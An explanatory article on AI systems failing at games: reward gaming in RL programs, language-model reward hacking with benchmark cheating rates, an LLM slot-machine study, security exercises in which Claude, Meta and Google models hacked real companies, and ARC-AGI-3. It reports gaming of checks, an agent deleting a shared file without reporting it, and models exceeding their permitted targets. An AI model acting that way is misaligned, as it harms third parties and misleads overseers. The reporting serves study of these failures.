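| Circle for 200 seconds, then race to the finish | 40 × 30 + 700 = 1,900 |

A penalty of more than 6 points a second would remove the incentive to circle, since a circling boat earns 6 points a second. A larger bonus for finishing would leave that incentive in place, because circling first would still add 1,200 points.

Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) warns that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in some measure of the current position, such as the distance to the finish. Under this rule, a boat that gains 10 points by moving forward loses 10 by moving back, so a full circle earns nothing.

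Even a score that ranks every result correctly can mislead a learning program. Suppose the designers of a racing game value a win at 10, third place at 1 and failing to finish at 0, while the score gives 2, 1 and 0. A program that wins 45% of its races and never finishes the others averages 0.9 points per race, and its average value to the designers is 4.5. If it switches to always coming third, its average score rises to 1, but its value to the designers falls to 1.

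*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that it is hard to design a score that a program can't raise while doing worse at the designers' goal. If the program can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, a score is safe only if it is the designers' goal on a different scale, or if either the score or the goal gives every behaviour the same value. Other safe scores exist when the program has only a limited list of behaviours to choose from. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner will find the harmful change when a score is unsafe.

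Designers often patch a score and then find another loophole. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, keeping the highest scorers in each generation. He first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some creatures became long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air. Patches worked better for Karl Sims, whose creatures at first gained speed by falling over but later developed real ways of moving.

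### Faults in the scoring

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, though most people would assume the aim is to finish quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement-learning program trained with those points as its reward. The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

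OpenAI had included the game in an internal test of racing ability, assuming that points would reflect progress around the course. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the program raced better than people. But most of the people were presumably trying to finish, so the 20% difference is between scores from two different activities.

Clark and Amodei suggested that programs could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of their play, or train on many racing games to learn the usual goal. They warned that training on many games could also teach the wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road never matters much.

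*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a single method meant to play many Nintendo games without detailed knowledge of any of them. Tom Murphy published it at a joke conference, but the software was real. The console's memory holds 2,048 small numbers, including the player's position, score and remaining lives. To work out the scoring, one program identified the numbers that tended to rise while Murphy briefly played each game. It also looked for ordered combinations of numbers, so moving from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counted as a rise even though the level number fell. A second program then tried many sequences of button presses on a simulated console and chose those that raised the numbers most.

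The method got through the first levels of Super Mario Bros. but failed at Tetris, in which players fit falling pieces together to clear lines. Murphy's program stacked the pieces badly, perhaps because placing any piece earns a few points, and never cleared a line. It paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and never resumed play.

The program could pause Tetris to avoid losing without having any concept of losing. Murphy had pressed the Start button, which also pauses the game, to get through the menus, so pausing was among the moves the program could copy. Discussing another game, Bubble Bobble, he suggests that the program scores pausing as modest progress because some numbers, such as the position in the music, keep rising. In Tetris, pausing probably scored higher than any continuation that ended the game.

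In Bubble Bobble, pausing was useful. The program once waited for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, until its random search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed play and killed three monsters.

### Faults in the game's code

Q\*bert is an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a method that improves a network by testing random changes. In each round, the computer made 798 altered copies of the network, had each copy play a game, and combined the changes from the 50 best:

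θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + σ Σ<sub>j=1…50</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>ε<sub>j</sub>.

Here θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the network's 1.7 million weights in round *t*, ε<sub>j</sub> for the random change in the copy that finished *j*th, and σ for the size of the changes. The factor *w*<sub>j</sub> gives more influence to better copies. The rule uses only the scores, so points from a bug count the same as points from good play.

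In one of the three training runs, the program found a bug. It completes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance to the second level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. The developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

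The trick was unreliable. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Its average score of 263,242, with a standard error of about 79,000, is therefore not typical of either its good games or its bad ones. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues also saw a program repeatedly lure an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform. They report that the program lost a life each time but earned enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the lost life. The accounts differ on whether the program exploited badly chosen point values or a bug in the game's code.

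Murphy's program also exploited a bug in Super Mario Bros. The game treats Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he touches it while moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. The program used this to bounce Mario off an enemy above him and onto a platform he would otherwise have missed.

### A fault in the opponents' programs

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on a board with no edges. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One used a neural network, developed with an evolutionary algorithm, that could select very distant squares.

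Lehman and colleagues report that networks that immediately chose a very distant square won often, but they don't give a number. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. At one byte per square, storing every square of a million-by-million board takes about a terabyte, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares could have ignored the distant stone and in effect gained a free turn.

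The three kinds of fault need different repairs:

| Game | Where the fault was | What would close the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Scoring chosen by the game's designers | Points for progress around the course |
| Tetris | Scoring inferred from memory | A measure that doesn't rise during a pause |
| Q\*bert | The game's code | A corrected game |
| Five-in-a-row | The opponents' use of memory | Opponents that store only occupied squares |

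None of these results is evidence of skill at the game itself. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, wins by capturing stones, which is a normal part of Go.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, partly for how surprising they were. Their collection shows that loopholes turn up in many kinds of work, but not how often.

### Whether "cheating" is the right word

A person who cheats knowingly breaks a rule, usually for an advantage and often in secret. The programs in these four games had no information about what any rule was for. They mostly didn't break written rules either, since pausing is allowed in Tetris and a distant square is legal on a board without edges. Lehman and colleagues compare such results to following the letter of the law while ignoring its spirit, and they point out that evolution has no foresight or intention. (The janken robot's engineers,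 by contrast, chose its loophole deliberately.)

The same blind process also produces solutions that researchers welcome. One team used evolution to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk after damage, and included a case in which its feet never touched the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution. Unlike the boat's circling, it was something the researchers wanted, but neither program had access to what they wanted. Calling the boat a cheat usefully warns people not to trust its score, but it blames the program for a fault in the scoring.

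Language models are a harder case because they can often state the rule they break. Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models took these shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the episodes in which a model took a shortcut, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

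A model that raises its score without playing as intended may have misjudged what the user would accept, as a person might. But "cheating" is a fair word when an agent ignores an instruction not to cheat while referring to that instruction in its reasoning, which MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports agents sometimes do.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so mentioning a rule doesn't prove that the model understood it. Researchers can partly test this by changing the instruction and checking whether the behaviour changes sensibly. If it does, the model is using the rule.

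### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test uses agent tasks rather than board games, and in each task a model does ordinary computer work for a user. It is separate from the security contests in which some agents have attacked real systems.

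*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Like the boat that collected points without racing, it met the stated goal in an unintended way.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
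| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which Faisal reports were spread across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Small differences in the table mean little, because the confidence intervals can be wide: the one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself.

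Newer models generally cheated less than older ones from the same company. The Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Changes in training may explain this, though the Gemini models may also differ in size.

Gray Swan's explanation of the habit is the same as the one for the boat. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company says that a model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the actual work. It recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, its probability of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities would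 be 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%.

Developers can also remove opportunities to cheat. In Thaman's tests, simple changes to the task environments cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution, so a low rate on ordinary tasks may not hold for harder ones.

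## Misjudged stakes: a losing slot machine and security contests with real targets

Language models have also done badly at games by misjudging what was at stake. In one experiment, models lost all their play money at a slot machine they could have left at any time. In a series of security exercises, models that were supposed to attack fictional companies broke into real ones.

### A slot machine that loses ten cents on the dollar

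Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times its size, so the models lost an average of ten cents per dollar bet (0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10), regardless of the size or timing of their bets. A bold bet can win in poker by making the opponent fold, but a slot machine has no opponent.

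The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for deciding how much of a balance to risk, gives the same answer. If a bet gains *b* dollars per dollar staked with probability *p* and otherwise loses the stake, the formula recommends betting the fraction *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* of the balance. Here the fraction is 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −0.05, and a negative fraction means not betting.

Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. The basic prompt gave the balance and the results so far, and offered a choice between betting and stopping. The researchers tested every combination of five optional additions to this prompt: instructions to set a target balance and to maximise the reward, a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning.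 This made 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 prompts. With two betting rules and 50 games for each combination, every model played 3,200 games.

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average total staked per game, free bets | Average loss per game, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $182 | $17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $483 | $52 |
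| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $128 | $11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | $27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | $60 |

For every model except Gemini, the average loss was close to a tenth of the money staked, as expected from the odds. Bankruptcy rates with fixed bets were low partly because losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. When the models could choose their bet size, a single $100 bet had a 70% chance of ending the game. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from one large opening bet.

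### Chasing losses and moving targets

Loss chasing means continuing to bet, often with larger stakes, to win back losses. Lee and colleagues measured it by the bet's share of the balance. After one loss, models that could choose their bets raised this share by 58% on average. Some of that rise is automatic because a loss shrinks the balance. A $10 bet is 10% of a $100 balance, but 11.1% of the $90 left after losing it. With fixed bets, where only this automatic effect was possible, the average rise was 10%.

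The models' written reasoning often mentioned recovering losses. Claude 3.5 Haiku also took three losses in a row as a sign of "a potential cold streak". Each bet on this machine wins 30% of the time, whatever came before, so any three rounds have a 34% chance of all being losses.

The researchers tested the effect of goals mainly in a second game, in which the models chose between a safe exit and three losing gambles. The riskiest and safest gambles had the same average loss, but the riskiest one's results varied more. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximise its reward made no difference. Setting a target had a large effect on the four commercial models, a small effect on Llama and almost no effect on Gemma.

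A target changes which bets are sensible. On the slot machine, a player who wants to turn $100 into $300 has a 30% chance by betting everything at once, but only about an 8% chance by betting $10 at a time, because each bet loses money on average and smaller bets mean making more of them. A model that followed the prompt's instruction to set a target therefore had some reason to take bigger risks.

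This doesn't explain why the models then raised their targets. Counting only goals they stated outright, the models raised their targets in 25% to 37% of games with the goal instruction and almost never without it. The four commercial models sometimes raised a target after reaching it, when they could have stopped with a profit.

### Large bets or too many bets?

Free betting allowed larger bets as well as more choice, so Lee and colleagues ran a control with the same maximum bet in both conditions. The model either had to bet the maximum every time or could bet any amount up to it. They tested three commercial models with all five extra prompt parts. At a $30 maximum, the average bankruptcy rate was 5% with fixed bets and 42% with free ones. At $70, the rates were 7% and 53%.

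These averages partly reflect whether the models played at all. When bets were fixed at $70, GPT-4o-mini declined to bet in 64% of its games, a sensible response that kept it from going bankrupt. Gemini is a better test because, at the $70 maximum, it played every game in both conditions. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and 62% when it could choose the amount, although its average bet was smaller when it could choose ($48 compared with $65). It also played twice as many rounds in those games.

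The researchers then gave Llama one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Average bet | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | $68 | 1.0 | 18% | 2% |
| Llama picks one bet size, up to $70, and keeps it | $37 | 1.9 | 45% | 5% |
| Llama picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | $31 | 15.9 | 100% | 85% |
| Llama picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | $31 | 15.1 | 100% | 80% |

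Choosing the bet size only once and raising the maximum bet to $100 both had little effect. Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could revise its bet after a loss. Its average bet was smaller under that rule, so its main mistake was to keep playing. Gemma's bankruptcy rate also rose under the same rule, but only from 1% to 15%.

### Play money, inviting prompts and old models

The money was imaginary, and bankruptcy did nothing but end the game. The results can't show whether a model that played until its balance ran out misjudged the value of the bets or was continuing a story about a casino.

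The prompts also encouraged play. Across the four models for which Lee and colleagues report these figures, the bankruptcy rate with free bets rose from 11.5% with none of the five extra prompt parts to 59% with all of them. With only the basic prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt.

Many of the prompts left out the odds, and without them a model can't be sure that stopping is best. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, included a slot machine whose chance of winning rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. A player would profit from that machine by continuing through a losing streak. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the hint about a hidden pattern may have suggested that the machine worked in a similar way. Among prompts with the same number of extra parts, those that gave both the payout and the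 chance of winning led to somewhat fewer bankruptcies. With three extra parts, for example, models went bankrupt 28% of the time with the full odds and 36% without them.

In the most informative control, the models were told that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice. The table shows results from 100 games per condition, with the models choosing their own bets up to $70.

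| Model | Bankrupt without the instruction | Bankrupt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |

The instruction almost eliminated bankruptcy in Gemini and Gemma, so their losses came largely from failing to work out what the odds implied or failing to act on it. Llama still went bankrupt in nearly half of its games. This is strong evidence that Llama failed to act on the stated value of a bet, but it comes from one small model released in 2024.

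All six models in the slot-machine study were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 or 2025. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested newer models on single choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano chose the gamble in 0.2% to 10% of the trials where it had the lower expected value. GPT-4o-mini, which was in both studies, did so in 53.6%. The newer models are better at valuing a single bet, but these trials didn't include losing streaks, and most of the slot-machine bankruptcies depended on what a model did after losing.

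*KellyBench* (2026) gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a longer task, betting through a whole season against market odds. Their losses came mainly from predictions that were less accurate than the market's, though poor risk management often increased the losses. Many of the models had tested their methods on past data and found apparent profits that disappeared when they bet in the simulation. A model can therefore lose money over many bets without chasing its losses. Neither study shows how a leading model from late 2026 would play the slot machine.

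### What the researchers mean by addiction

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for patterns of behaviour that match clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses and raising one's own goals. They don't claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal, and they don't address questions about experience or suffering.

They also looked for an internal cause in Llama and Gemma. These models represent their input as long lists of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average numbers for unusually cautious bets from those for unusually bold ones, after allowing for the balance and the round. Adding this difference to a model's internal numbers made it bet a larger share of its balance, and removing it made the share smaller. The experiment shows that something measurable inside the models influences how much they bet, but it doesn't show that either model wants to gamble.

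The same caution applies to what models write about losing. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how winning or losing various amounts would feel. Most models rated gains as more intense than equal losses when considering one outcome at a time. This asymmetry largely disappeared from their choices, so the ratings were a poor guide to how they would bet.

### Security exercises that reached real companies

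In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contestant has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Security specialists practise with these exercises, and AI companies use them to measure their models' abilities. Breaking in is correct only if the target belongs to the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during such exercises. In September the company added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. According to Anthropic, the prompt in each case described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test set-up had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in bounds. The runs lasted 10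 to 34 hours and did not include the security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public models.

| Model | How its written reasoning described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, belonging to other contestants | It recognised a real company and stopped |
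| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | It lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security companies that check new software, and the model then entered one company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered user records at a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.

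### The evidence that models discounted

Claude Mythos 5 found many real websites and encountered real defences against bots. When security companies' scanners reacted to its software, it treated the scanners in its reasoning as scripted parts of the exercise. It described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

To test whether the model could recognise these signs, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the question, as it did for 27% of the results. That explains only part of the gap, because the original model called the other 72% simulated.

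Some doubt was reasonable, since the prompt had said there was no internet access. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. One sign changes the odds only to 99 to 2, but after seven independent signs they are 99 to 128, and reality is the more likely explanation. A model that explains away each sign and returns to 99 to 1 will never reach that conclusion.

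The internal research model investigated the question at length but reached the wrong answer. A separate copy judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model's own reasoning at the time had judged only 31% to be real. The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

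Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, assuming that if it could reach a system with the right name, that system must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic questioned it at points during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Adding evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour in replays, but adding a notice forbidding access greatly reduced its activity.

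### Anthropic's change of verdict

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdraws this explanation in its September assessment, acknowledging that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

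Experiments with edited records of the Mythos 5 run support the change. When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs of a real internet made it mention that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took the harmful step in about 45% of replays, about the same as without the added signs. Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

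Going ahead was also a mistake by the model's own estimate of the odds. When Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. If finding the flag has value *G* and attacking a real company does harm *H*, then at 5% going ahead has a positive expected value only if 0.95*G* > 0.05*H*, or *H* < 19*G*. The flag in a practice exercise is worth very little, so even a 5% risk of harming a real company was a good reason to stop and check.

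Anthropic considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of problem. Each involved one model pursuing its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to hide evidence. Some of its findings depend on AI graders, whose judgements staff could only partly check. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, and Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the independent research firm METR is investigating with broad access to records and staff.

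Training may have encouraged Claude's habit of assuming it is in a simulation, because many training tasks are simulated and the assumption is usually correct there. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company now calls this a mistake, though it hasn't found a single root cause of the behaviour.

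In a simulated version of the exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

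### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model entered another company's systems after the testing firm Irregular accidentally left internet access open. Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* distinguishes these cases from one at OpenAI, where an agent found its own way onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

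Sabin (2026) reported in September, in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that the fictional targets shared names with real companies, much as in the Opus 4.7 case. Google's Heather Adkins said that the model "thought" the websites were part of the test, and that it stopped in all three instances. If that is accurate, Gemini corrected itself more reliably than the Claude models did. But Google's account rests on a short statement and could miss a lot, as Anthropic's first explanation did before the company changed its verdict.

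TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* dates the Google incident to May 2026 and suggests it may have been the first of its kind. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened earlier, in January.

### Misvaluing a bet and mistaking the world for a game

The slot-machine players had a correct description of their situation, at least when the prompt included the odds, but chose a losing bet over stopping. Mythos 5 and the internal research model mistook real targets for simulated ones. Attacking them would have been the right way to play if they had been simulated. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but misjudged the game's boundaries.

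These errors need different corrections. Stating the expected value was enough to correct most of the slot-machine players that had gone bankrupt. Opus 4.7 needed to know which systems it had permission to enter, which it could not have learned by calculating the flag's value more carefully. Mythos 5 needed both a better estimate of whether its target was real and some penalty for being wrong. Watson's designers had to assign a value to each result before it could bet, but a capture-the-flag exercise scores only the flag, so harm to outsiders does not affect the score.

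In both cases, models also tended to continue what they had started. Llama always bet again after its first loss when it could choose a new amount. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise just before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Having a way to quit helped some of the models in the security exercises. The internal research model's original target had shut down during the run, so its task was impossible. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could give up if the exercise had failed, it gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

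## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players have to work out for themselves what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. In March the best language models scored below 1%. By November one had scored 100%, though a model's score depends heavily on what the software around it lets it remember.

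### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that a benchmark score gives little idea of how a system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Developers can make a system good at a known task by building in knowledge of the task, as Berliner did with BKG, or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice, as Tesauro did with TD-Gammon. With enough of either, they can reach whatever level of skill they want, so the system's skill reflects their effort.

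Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after a million. They would be evenly matched, but the first is a much better learner.

This definition is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list everything the model learned from its training text. So Chollet designed puzzles where that knowledge would be little help. Each puzzle in his first set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the new games, credits the first real progress by language models to OpenAI's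 o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2.

In both sets, the solver receives all the evidence at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to gather it by trying things.

### 135 games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The games' public names, such as ls20, are also meaningless.

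The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. When the foundation tests a model, it tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

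The designers tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

ARC Prize (2026) announced the result as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," but the two figures measure different things. The 100% means that every game was solved by at least some people, which the selection rule guaranteed, while the 0.26% measures efficiency.

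### Ten actions against a hundred

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model completes it in *a* actions, the level's score is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>.

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1%, and a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Squaring the ratio gives a low score to a model that stumbles on the solution by trying everything. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one without lowering its score.

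In March, the baseline came from the second-best of the ten first-time players, and the score for a level was capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the technical report instead uses the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. It also raises the cap for a level to 115%, so finishing one level in fewer actions can make up for taking more on another, but the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

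Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. An invented example shows how severe the rule is:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Contribution to the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 2.4% |
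| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | | 17.4% |

This model finished four of the five levels and scored 17.4%. Official runs also stop when a model reaches five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level earns about 4% or more, and the example of 100 actions against a human's 10 can't occur in them.

People lose points under this rule too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score about the same. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says that people reliably score above 90%, and takes a model's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten. Both claims treat the score as the share of games solved.

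### A bucket of paint, and a game mistaken for Breakout

In the public game cd82, the player uses a bucket of paint to copy a small target picture shown in the top left corner. One key turns the bucket and another dips it. The direction the bucket faces determines which side gets the paint, so the player should turn the bucket to match the target and then dip it.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at one game. By its fourth action, the model had found that the first key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had identified what the second key did to the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero. This was the most common kind of failure in the 160 replays ARC Prize examined. The models identified what an action did but couldn't turn that into a rule for the whole game.

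They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. It mistook ls20, which depends on key combinations, for Breakout, an arcade game about bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It then spent its actions testing ideas that made sense only in Breakout, and scored zero on ls20 too.

Winning one level didn't always help a model win the next. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and got no further.

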